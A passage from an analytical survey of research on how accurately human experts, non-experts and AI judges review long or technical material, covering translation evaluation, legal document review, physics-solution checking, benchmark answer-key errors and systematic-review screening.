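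The best way to present a text probably depends on where its errors are. Läubli, Simianer and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Text Presentation on Translator Performance*, found that translators identified errors within sentences faster when the text appeared one sentence at a time. But in *Effects of Translator–Computer Interaction Mode and Educational Levels on Textual Coherence Quality*, 20 professional translators were more accurate and efficient with continuous text when correcting errors in pronouns and other words that refer back to an earlier sentence.

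### Longer documents in two translation campaigns

These experiments mostly compare sentences with short documents. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) examined the effect of document length, using about 27,000 document scores from the 2019 and 2020 evaluation campaigns of the Conference on Machine Translation. In 2019, annotators rated one segment at a time and could not go back, then saw the whole document and scored it. In 2020, they had the whole document on one screen throughout, with each segment next to its source, which took them 68% longer for the same number of segments.

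The time annotators spent on the document score stopped growing beyond about 20 segments in the 2019 interface, but kept growing in 2020. Agreement about document scores fell steadily with length in 2020, but in 2019 it leveled off and ended up higher for the longest documents. Grundkiewicz and colleagues read this as a possible sign of overload, in which annotators gave long documents a default or "safe" score. If they are right, this is a case of reviewers agreeing more because they examined the material less.

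The times could also be explained by annotators scoring documents from memory. Annotators in 2019 took 12 seconds on average to score a document, and the average document had about 16 segments, so they can't have reread much of it, but they had just rated every segment. If they relied on memory, there is no obvious reason for a longer document to take more time. Their document scores correlated slightly better with the scores of the last five segments (0.88) than with those of the first five (0.85), as one would expect if memory fades. But the 2020 annotators, who had the text in front of them, showed much the same difference.

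A comparison made after the fact can't settle which explanation is right. The two campaigns used different texts and translation systems, and annotators weren't randomly assigned to interfaces. Long articles may also have differed from short ones in subject or difficulty. Whether agreement about documents improved in 2020 even depends on the statistic. Kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.33 when scores within 15 points of each other counted as equal, but a version of Krippendorff's alpha that weights disagreements by size fell from 0.34 to 0.28 for the four languages that appeared in both years.

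Grundkiewicz and colleagues say that a more conclusive answer would require using the same annotators and documents in both interfaces. The documents should also contain known errors, because otherwise it is hard to tell a default score from a considered one.

### Length as a cue to quality

Length can also shift all reviewers' verdicts in the same direction without affecting how much they agree. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators tended to rate longer texts as more subjective, with a correlation of 0.34 between rating and word count across 1,000 texts. Length did not explain the larger disagreements between them. The longer texts may really have been more subjective. The correlation between length and rating was much stronger in legal texts than in news, where it was close to zero.

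Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied document length in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. Their annotators were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience, 11 from two large American law firms and the rest recruited through a data company. The lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. For each task, the researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write versions at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate.

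When lawyers compared versions from different levels, they preferred the higher-level version 66.9% of the time. That version was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so always picking the longer document would have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

To separate length from intended quality, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers return to 300 pairs they had already judged. The excellent version stayed the same, but the model replaced the shorter, weaker version with a new weaker version that was longer than the excellent one by about the same amount. For example, if the excellent version had 1,500 words and the old weaker version had 1,000, the new weaker version had about 2,000. The lawyers' preference for the excellent version fell from 70.3% of these pairs to 43.7%.

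Yang and colleagues divide the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

- before the reversal, 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the reversal, 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so length is associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

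The calculation assumes that extra length helps the excellent version exactly as much as reduced length hurts it, and that the new versions did not differ from the old ones in any other relevant way. Yang and colleagues caution against calling the 66% a bias. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and contain more useful detail, so lawyers may have good reason to prefer it. The new versions may have been better than the ones they replaced, whatever level the model was told to aim for.

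Some other results hint that lawyers in the original comparisons used a rule of thumb. They did not favor the higher-level version more strongly when the difference in word count was larger, so they may have been influenced more by which version was longer than by how much longer it was. The median comparison took less than two minutes, which Yang and colleagues say may partly reflect shortcuts such as favoring the longer text. But each lawyer compared the same three documents in pairs, so later comparisons needed less reading.

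### What agreement leaves open

The lawyers agreed with their colleagues' majority choice 66.2% of the time. They could have reached that level of agreement by weighing the legal analysis, the length, or both.

Agreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. If each item has one right answer, two reviewers who give different answers can't both be right. So if they agree on a share A of the items, their average accuracy is at most (1 + A)/2. For set B in Castilho's 2020 experiment, raw agreement on adequacy was 63% for sentences, which limits average accuracy to about 82%, and 25% for articles, which limits it to about 63%. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because reviewers can make the same mistake.

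The kappas therefore don't show whether the translators in that experiment were more accurate about articles or about sentences. Kim and colleagues could show that their raters' scores had missed something only because the researchers knew which documents they had stitched together.

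## Studies that compare experts with non-experts

Researchers who lack an answer key often hire experts and treat their verdicts as correct. Having experts and non-experts judge the same material shows how much the verdicts depend on who judges, but not whether the experts are right. Translation suits such comparisons because many people speak two languages well but have never worked as translators.

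### Professional translators and other readers

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) re-examined the Chinese-to-English system that Läubli and colleagues had studied. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked a human translation of each sentence against translations by Microsoft and Google. On text originally written in Chinese, the translators agreed with one another more than the researchers did (kappa of 0.254 versus 0.130). Both groups ranked the human translation first, but the researchers' preference for it over Microsoft's was not statistically significant, even though they made more comparisons.

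Later results were less consistent. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) compared translators with people who had an advanced command of the source language. From English to German, translators agreed with each other more than the non-translators did (kappa of 0.326 versus 0.266). From English to Russian, agreement was almost the same in both groups (0.239 and 0.238), and both preferred the human translation to the machine's. Each kappa comes from only two to four people, so personal habits could have created a difference between the groups or hidden one.

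For German-to-English translation, two translators preferred a human translation to the machine's, one by 46% of sentences to 34% and the other by 57% to 35%. The only non-translator preferred the machine's, by 66% to 19%. This may reflect one person's unusual taste, though the judges in the original competition had not favored the human translation either, finding no significant difference between the two. Those judges had compared both with a reference, another human translation that happened to be closer in wording to the machine's, and Toral concludes that it probably biased them. The translators, who worked from the German, also preferred the human translation to the reference.

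Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, made a much larger comparison, using ten versions of the same news articles in each of two language pairs. Crowd workers and professional translators rated each segment from 0 to 6 with the whole document available. Other professionals marked individual errors and graded their severity. Some of the versions were human translations, and they ranked as follows:

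| | Original competition | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, human A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, human B | 9 (of 9) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The two middle columns best show the effect of expertise because the raters used the same scale. Professionals rated every human translation higher than every machine translation, but crowd workers did not. Crowd workers also gave all the translations similar scores. For English to German, their average scores for the best and worst translations differed by 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for professionals.

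Linguists produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. If so, they lacked the ability to recognize a correct translation in an unfamiliar form.

There is also no independent answer key here, because the error marking that the researchers call a "platinum standard" is itself the judgment of professionals. However, two separate groups of professionals produced similar rankings, which suggests that they share standards.

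The two professional methods agreed much less about individual segments, with a rank correlation of only about 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Professionals also differed in strictness. In Chinese-to-English translation, the strictest of the six recorded 1.8 times as many error points per segment as the most lenient, although all six rated similar amounts of work from every system. These differences matter more when one expert decides whether to accept one piece of work than in an average over many segments.

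### The standards of a field

Experts contribute partly by knowing which faults count. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested this on AI judges that had to identify bad sources, such as commercial or state-controlled ones, in AI answers. A judge built on the AI agent Claude Code with guidance from experts had a kappa of 0.79 with experts. Claude Code without the guidance had a kappa of 0.03, and another agent, Codex, had 0.30. The guidance clearly passed on these experts' standards. However, the comparison was preliminary, and it can't show that the standards were right, because the judges were tested against the same kind of expert verdict.

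Shared standards can also make experts agree on questions that look like matters of opinion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and an AI model predicted whether pairs of them would disagree. One objection in a review was that a medical test had a low positive predictive value, meaning that many of its positive results were false. The model predicted that the experts would disagree, since the paper's limited scope might excuse the problem, but both accepted the objection. The researchers found this pattern repeatedly among 30 cases in which the model had wrongly predicted disagreement. They also examined 50 cases in which it had wrongly predicted agreement, so experts with a common background still sometimes disagree.

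### Long reports and closeness to the subject

An expert in computer science may know little about the topic of a particular report in the field. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied how close the topic was to the reviewer's own work. Their five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, compared long AI-written reports that answered research questions and cited the literature.

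In the main setting, the researchers assigned 200 questions at random. Two experts independently read three reports on each question and ranked them, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. When the researchers split the rankings into pairs, the experts gave the same verdict (one report better, the other better, or a tie) on 55.0% of pairs.

The 55% agreement rate counts a tie against a narrow preference as a full disagreement. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but that can't be right as described, because giving half credit to all of the other 45% of pairs would raise agreement to only 77.5%. Full credit could produce their figure, which would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

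Agreement also depended on which systems had written the reports. It was 73.1% for comparisons between a highly ranked system and the lowest-ranked one, and 55.3% for comparisons between the two best. Low agreement was therefore partly due to the reports being similar in quality, not just to their length or technical content.

In the "near-expert" setting, four experts each judged reports on five existing questions that they considered within or near their expertise. In the "deep-expert" setting, all five wrote five new questions each, on topics they knew intimately, and judged the reports that answered them. The researchers then measured how often the experts agreed with an AI judge about which of two reports was better:

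| | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of expected content | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Claims fully supported by citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. They suggest that people who know the literature have more specific expectations about how fully a citation should support a claim. But the two settings had only 60 and 75 pairs, so each difference has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, even if the pairs are treated as independent. The questions, one of the systems and one of the experts also differed between settings.

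A follow-up gives better evidence of how closer knowledge of a subject affects experts' judgments. The researchers showed experts 151 cases in which they and the AI judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, often with the AI's reasons. Experts in both settings insisted on their own answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. Near-experts switched to the AI's answer more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Near-experts may have switched because the AI explained something they hadn't known, or because they couldn't tell whether the explanation was sound.

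The study doesn't show whether deep experts agree more with *one another*, because only one expert judged each question in the near-expert and deep-expert settings. Two experts in a small medical study, *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was −0.15 between their overall ratings and 0.11 among non-experts. The researchers used different versions of the measure for the two groups, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. The measure also comes out low when the rated items are similar in quality, and the two experts' ratings typically differed by only 0.67 points.

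None of these comparisons gives the share of errors that reviewers caught. *EduPanel* (2026) planted mistaken ratings among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They evidently missed many errors even in their own field, but the study had no non-experts to compare them with.

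### Physicists checking a chain of reasoning

Technical problems often have one right answer, which should make agreement easier. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three AI models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be difficult for AI. Each solution had numbered steps, typically about ten.

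In a pilot with 18 other solutions, six physicists independently answered three questions about each. The share of cases in which two physicists gave the same answer was:

| | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93% |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 86% |
| Which step is the first false one? | 43% |

Agreement was 93% on the final answer and 43% on the first false step, or 64% if steps one apart count as the same. The solutions were the same throughout, so length can't explain the drop, but the task changed. A reviewer can judge the final answer by comparing it with a reference answer, but to find the first false step, they have to follow the physics line by line and decide what counts as false.

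That decision caused some of the disagreement. Suppose step 2 says that an object fell from height 2R when the problem says R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final answer. One physicist might name step 2 and another step 7, though both understand the solution. Yeadon and colleagues settled on naming the earliest false statement. They also had to decide how to treat approaches that a model tried and then abandoned, which was the largest source of disagreement. They decided that trying a bad approach is not an error, but making a false statement while trying it is.

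Clearer rules would presumably raise agreement, but the pilot can't show by how much. It also included only physicists, so it measures how well experts agree on specialized material, not how much their expertise helps.

### What a reference answer does to a verdict

Organizations could try to make up for missing knowledge by giving reviewers the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on eight AI reviewers, which had to say whether each of the 237 solutions contained an error. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of sound solutions passed, so that guessing scores 0.5. It was 0.637 without the reference answer and 0.796 with it. (It was 0.614 when reviewers saw one step at a time without the answer.)

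Giving AI reviewers the correct answer mostly helped them check the conclusion. Their average catch rate rose by 30 percentage points on the 83 of 107 flawed solutions that had wrong final answers. It fell by 8 points on the other 24, which reached the right answer despite an error, though this decline could be due to chance. A reviewer who ignored the reasoning and flagged every wrong final answer would miss all 24 but still score 0.888, higher than the average AI reviewer given the answer.

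Only two of those 24 errors invalidated the argument for the answer itself. In one, the model had to say, among other things, whether a mute raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency of a violin. It argued that the *amplitude* goes down, which doesn't answer the question, although the frequency goes down too.

The researchers then gave seven of the reviewers false reference answers, described as known to be correct, and left the solutions unchanged:

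- For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the researchers presented the solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The share flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no answer at all.
- For 50 sound solutions, they supplied a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share flagged rose by 58 points compared with the true answer. In 83% of the new flags, the reviewer blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

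The false answers also led reviewers to pass solutions whose errors they had found on their own. In 177 cases, a reviewer without a reference answer had correctly identified the step containing the error. Reviewers passed 98 of these solutions when given a false answer that matched the solution, compared with only two when given the true answer. Stronger reviewers were also misled. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions without a reference answer, but only 19% when given a false answer that matched them.

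Deferring to an answer that is supposed to be correct is reasonable up to a point, since the answer is evidence about the solution. But this deference means that a test that gives reviewers the answer overstates how well they can check an argument without it. It is unknown whether human reviewers defer as much. Toral's competition judges seem to have relied on their reference translation, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that having the reference answers may have led them to miss subtle errors in solutions that reached the correct answer.

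### Errors in answer keys written by experts

False reference answers also occur naturally. While preparing the study, Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged that 16 had wrong or physically impossible reference answers.

Experts wrote and reviewed the answers in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors, reports that nearly 1,000 specialists submitted questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields gave each question one to three reviews, and organizers and expert reviewers then approved the final set. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have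 to fully check its accuracy. The research company FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and found nearly 29 percent of them wrong or misleading.

The selection process also favored mistakes. Before human review, the organizers tested each question on leading AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key appears to fail, so the question is kept. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts and sent about 13,000 questions to reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt was a different question and that 5% had wrong keys that no model matched. All 3,500 of these would reach the reviewers and make up 27% of the 13,000. The benchmark's high error rate shows that expert review failed to remove many of the errors, but because of this selection it does not measure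 how often experts are wrong in general.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked each question, answer and explanation, several AI models attempted the question, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions without changes. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and in-house experts settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

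Some of the 1,143 revisions only improved an explanation or corrected notation, so there were fewer wrong answers than revisions. When Zhai and colleagues retested AI models on the revised questions whose wording or answer had changed, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. This suggests that many of the corrections were right, but the evidence isn't fully independent, because AI answers had been used to help identify suspicious questions and check the corrections.

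AI can also look for errors in the answer keys of other specialized tests. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 challenged the keyed answers to 125 of 612 medical exam questions, and a second AI reviewer told to defend each of those answers could not. Most of the 612 were questions that leading models disagreed on or that every model got wrong, so the share of challenged answers would be lower in the whole exam. Clinicians still have to decide how many of the challenges are correct.

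### Mistakes and legitimate disagreement

Some corrections to Humanity's Last Exam are hard to dispute. One chemistry question gave molecular masses that were inconsistent with each other, so it had no correct answer, and any expert who accepted it made a mistake.

In other cases, the question is ambiguous. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because the answer depends on a maximum number of loading cycles that the question doesn't state. The reference answer uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard, so two engineers could give different answers without either being wrong.

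It isn't always obvious which kind of case one is looking at. A computer science question in *HLE-Verified* was about speculative decoding, in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked for the rate at which the second model should accept the draft when the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers when drafting and checking. Zhai and colleagues classified this answer as an error and changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. One could also say the question's author was describing real hardware and should have said so.

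Zhai and colleagues classed a question as uncertain if experts couldn't resolve a dispute about it, but also if it required unusual assumptions, outside references or knowledge that their reviewers lacked. The 689 uncertain questions therefore don't measure legitimate disagreement. Among questions that failed the first check, more than a third of the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine were plainly wrong, and very few were uncertain. In physics, engineering and the humanities, about two-thirds or more were uncertain. These differences may reflect which experts were available as much as the fields themselves.

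Expert agreement varies between narrower specialties too. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged whether AI answers stated particular claims. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for sepsis, 0.52 for cardiology and 0.20 for immunology, though the immunology figure rests on only 16 claims. The experts disagreed mainly about whether an answer stated a claim or didn't address it. A clearer definition of "stated" might settle these disagreements, while more medical knowledge would not necessarily do so.

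An agreement figure limits how accurate experts can be on average only when there is one right answer. If there is, the physicists' 43% agreement on the first false step means that their average accuracy was at most about 72%. The same calculation would limit the experts in the Hwang study to 77.5% if one verdict on each pair of reports was right. But one of those experts cared most about relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims, so they could disagree about which report was better without either having misread it.

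## Repeat reviews and planted errors in professional document review

Lawyers, medical researchers and journal referees all review large amounts of text. Most studies of them measure how often trained people err or disagree on long or technical material. These studies don't vary length or specialization, so they can't show that either causes the errors. Two studies come closer, one by testing whether people disagree more about longer documents and the other by comparing law students with library science students.

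### The same documents reviewed twice

In American lawsuits and government investigations, a party often has to hand over every document that bears on a request from the other side. Lawyers call these documents *responsive*. To find them, a team may have to sort more than a million emails and files. The documents are often short and reviewers assess them one at a time, so the burden comes more from their number than their length.

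Most documents in a review collection aren't responsive, so two reviewers can agree on most of them without agreeing on which ones are responsive. Researchers therefore often report *overlap*, the number of documents that both reviewers flag divided by the number that at least one of them flags. If one reviewer flags documents W, X, Y and Z, and another flags V, W and X, both have flagged two of the five documents, so the overlap is 40%.

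Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, compared assessors' judgments of whether news articles were relevant to 49 search topics. The person who had written each topic judged the articles, and two other professional assessors judged them again. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, give the overlap between pairs of assessors as 42% to 49%. Yet Voorhees found that search systems kept nearly the same ranking whichever assessor's judgments she used to score them, much as the professional translators in the Freitag study disagreed about single items but produced similar rankings overall.

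Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, used documents from a real investigation. When Verizon acquired the telephone company MCI, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items for the US Department of Justice. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each judged the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original verdicts. The original lawyers had flagged 488 of these documents, while team A flagged 1,209 and team B flagged 1,438. The published counts give these measures of agreement:

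| | Original and team A | Original and team B | Teams A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 75.6% | 72.0% | 70.3% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Overlap | 16.3% | 15.8% | 28.1% |

The two teams had higher raw agreement with the original lawyers than with each other, but lower kappa and overlap. A reviewer who flagged nothing would have agreed with the original lawyers on 90% of the documents, more than either team did.

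The teams flagged documents more readily than the original lawyers, but this explains only part of the disagreement. If team A had just applied a broader standard, it would have flagged nearly all of the 488 documents that the lawyers had flagged, but it flagged only 238 of them. Oot, who was a senior Verizon lawyer and co-wrote the study, then made the final decision on the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed and judged only 375 of them responsive.

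The original review ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. Roitblat and colleagues think fatigue and inattention almost certainly affected it, and they doubt that many of the lawyers knew much about the business issues when they started. The study can't separate these causes.

Unanimous agreement becomes rarer as more teams review the same documents. Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for a company that sold legal review technology, report that seven teams coded the same 28,000 documents. Any two teams agreed on between 66% and 85% of the documents, but all seven agreed on only 43%.

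### Human error or unclear relevance

Low overlap could mean that reviewers make mistakes, or that the request leaves it unclear which documents are responsive. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, used a game to show that disagreement alone can't establish which explanation is correct. They asked eleven prominent figures in legal document review to look at 25 drawings of the letter T and, without using a ruler, pick out those that were taller than they were wide. Every letter had a right answer, because its height and width differed by more than 5%. But pairs of players agreed on from 12% to 100% of the letters, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

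They then used data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests of search technology run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2009, law students and professional reviewers judged about 49,000 documents, mostly emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, against seven mock legal requests. Teams testing search methods could appeal these decisions to a senior lawyer. They appealed 2,976, and the lawyers reversed 2,652 of them.

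Grossman and Cormack reread samples of the reversed verdicts and judged that the first reviewer had been clearly wrong in nearly 90% of cases and the senior lawyer in about 5%. They found only about 5% arguable, although they had expected most to be.

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article gives examples from 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed. They attributed 65% of the misses to plain error, such as passing over an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. when the request was about destroying documents. In another 31%, the reviewer had departed from the written guidelines. For example, one reviewer missed an email from someone leaving work early for a stepson's football game, although the request was about football and gambling and the senior lawyer had decided that children's football counted. The remaining 4% were arguable.

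Other researchers disagree. According to *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), a post on the lawyer's blog e-Discovery Team, Webber, Chandar and Carterette concluded that relevance is inherently fuzzy and that error is only part of the explanation. Senior lawyers who took part in TREC in 2008 also said that lawyers judge relevance differently depending on the opponent, the case and the risk of handing over too much.

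The 2012 sample probably overrepresented clear errors, since teams had little reason to appeal a verdict they didn't expect to overturn. It also left out the 324 appeals that failed, but even if all of those were arguable, arguable cases would make up only about 15% of appeals. More seriously, neither author was independent. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the request about destroying documents, and Cormack had worked on one of the teams that could appeal.

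Without seeing the earlier verdicts, Grossman also reconsidered the ten documents from that request on which Cormack had disagreed with her or found the answer arguable. She confirmed five of her own decisions, reversed three and called two arguable. This shows that an expert's final ruling can change, but ten contested documents are a poor measure of her usual consistency.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an error. A reviewer can reasonably leave out the email about the stepson before anyone has ruled that children's football counts, but leaving it out is a mistake once that ruling is in the guidelines. The TREC evidence therefore supports human error as the main cause of disagreement when reviewers have detailed written guidelines, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers who have only the request.

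### Technical subjects and longer documents

The TREC requests differed in how technical they were. Grossman and Cormack estimated how the human reviewers would have done on the whole collection of 836,165 documents, using the senior lawyers' rulings. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are responsive:

| Request | Reviewers | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79% | 89% |
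| Destroying documents | Professionals | 37% | 26% |
| Meeting financial forecasts | Professionals | 25% | 13% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | Law students | 80% | 27% |
| "Prepay" commodity transactions | Law students | 76% | 5% |

Technical subjects did not consistently lower the catch rate. Students caught 80% of the documents about an accounting standard, while professionals caught 37% of those about destroying documents, a subject anyone can understand. One likely reason is that the guidelines for the accounting request named the relevant transactions and companies, so reviewers could look for names instead of working out the accounting. But different people handled different requests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

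In *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, Wang (2011) tested the effect of legal knowledge more directly. Four law students and four library science students judged the same 100 documents for each of four TREC requests. Both groups identified 65% of the responsive documents. The law students correctly rejected 88% of the nonresponsive documents, compared with 82% for the library science students. Overall accuracy was about 77% for the law students and 73% for the library science students.

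One of the four requests concerned the accounting standard. All eight students had their highest or second-highest catch rate on it, and said the guidelines helped them judge documents they didn't fully understand. Good instructions can evidently replace some knowledge of a field when reviewers have to decide what a document is about. They would probably help less if reviewers had to decide whether the accounting was right.

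The study had only four people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit of legal training. Catch rates varied much more between individuals than between groups, ranging from 26% to 88% on particular requests. The law students' training was also in law rather than finance.

Longer documents slowed the students down. Most of the documents that took a student more than ten minutes were much longer than the rest, and the students had usually marked them as difficult. Students were less accurate on documents they found difficult, but Wang did not test whether length itself lowered accuracy.

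Chandar, Webber and Carterette, in *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement*, tested whether length affected disagreement in the Voorhees data. The three assessors disagreed slightly more often about longer articles, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). They disagreed clearly more often about articles with high entropy, a measure of how widely an article's vocabulary is spread. Longer articles tend to use a wider range of words, so length may partly explain this result.

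Contrary to expectation, assessors disagreed more about articles that scored as easy to read. Chandar and colleagues noticed that many of these were transcripts of speeches and interviews, which have short sentences but shift between topics. That would fit the idea that reviewers struggle to give one verdict on mixed material. But the articles averaged only about 550 words, so the study doesn't show what happens over fifty pages.

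Very short texts don't guarantee agreement either. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated the Voorhees design with passages of about 30 words and found an overlap of only 15%. The assessors used four grades of relevance instead of two and had just a short query, without the longer descriptions that Voorhees's assessors had. The ranking of search systems was again stable, except that the best systems now scored about as well as human assessors. At that level, disagreement between people makes it hard to tell whether a further gain is real.

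Grossman and Cormack argued in 2011 that people working with software could do better than people reading everything. The software-assisted reviews in their comparison had an average precision of 85%, against 32% for the human reviewers. The difference in average catch rate, 77% against 59%, was not statistically significant. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven competing teams, including Cormack's own, because these seemed most likely to support their case.

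Having people screen the software's selections also introduces errors. In a reply to defenders of review by lawyers, Grossman and Cormack (2021) cite their own finding that this screening raises precision but lowers the catch rate, because reviewers remove irrelevant documents but also throw out some relevant ones that the software had found.

### Screening studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question. Two people usually screen the abstracts from a literature search, then read the full text of those that seem promising. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, examined 25 reviews by one American center, in which 85 people screened 139,467 references. They counted a screener's verdict on an abstract as an error if it differed from the final decision about the study.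 By this measure, 10.76% of verdicts were errors.

The measured error rate is easy to misread because only 5.48% of references ended up in the reviews. A screener who rejected every abstract without reading it would have had an error rate of 5.48%, about half the measured rate.

The published averages also show that most errors were of the less serious kind, in which a screener passed an abstract that the team later dropped. Either screener could send a study on to the next stage, so at most one of the two verdicts on each study in the final list was a wrong rejection. Wrong rejections therefore made up at most half of 5.48%, or 2.7% of all verdicts. The less serious errors made up the other 8 percentage points or more. Many of those verdicts were probably sensible, because an abstract may not contain enough information to rule a study out.

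The same arithmetic leaves the catch rate almost unknown. The average screener could have missed anywhere from none of the studies that belonged in the review, if there were no wrong rejections, to half of them, if wrong rejections made up 2.7% of verdicts. Studies that both screeners wrongly rejected do not appear in the records.

Error rates ranged from 5.76% in hematology to 21.11% in primary care. This range is weak evidence about specialization, because each field had only one to seven reviews, and reviewers in some fields passed far more abstracts to the next stage than reviewers in others.

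*Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarizes three studies that measured the catch rate directly. Single screeners caught between 47% and 90% of eligible studies, while pairs caught an estimated 99% to 100%. Pairs catch more because a study is kept if either screener votes for it. If each screener independently catches 80% of eligible studies, the pair catches 96% (1 − 0.2²), and if each catches 90%, the pair catches 99%. Two who catch 47% each would catch only 72%, so the successful pairs can't have resembled the weakest individuals.

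Double screening adds work beyond the second reading of each abstract. If each screener wrongly passes 10% of ineligible abstracts, the pair passes 19%, and someone then has to read those papers in full. Screeners also differ in how many abstracts they pass. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, single reviewers passed between 109 and 217 of the same roughly 2,200 abstracts.

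Comparing abstract screening with full-text screening would vary length directly, since the same people apply the same criteria to a short and a long account of each study. However, Wang and colleagues couldn't measure errors at the full-text stage because the center had not tracked disagreements there. They cite estimates that a screener spends 0.9 minutes on an abstract and 7 minutes on a full text. If an abstract has 250 words and a paper has 5,000, screeners cover about 280 words a minute in the abstract and 710 in the paper, presumably because they skim the paper for the details they need. A fair comparison would have to allow for this skimming, and for the full text often containing information missing from the abstract.

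According to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Cochrane, which sets standards for systematic reviews, accepts a single screener for abstracts when two aren't feasible but considers two people essential for the final decision on full texts. Cochrane may want more care simply because that decision is final, so the stricter rule doesn't show that full texts are harder to judge.

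*Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, published in November 2025, compares an AI platform with human reviewers on 160 abstracts. The platform passed 107 of the 119 abstracts that the humans passed (90%) and rejected 24 of the 41 that the humans rejected (59%). Its decisions matched the humans' on 82% of the abstracts, while passing every abstract would have produced 74% agreement.

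The human reviewers disagreed about 22 abstracts, which a third person settled. The platform differed from the humans' final verdicts on 29 abstracts, including six of the disputed ones. The comparison treats the human verdicts as correct, so it can't show whether the platform was right in some of these cases.

### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

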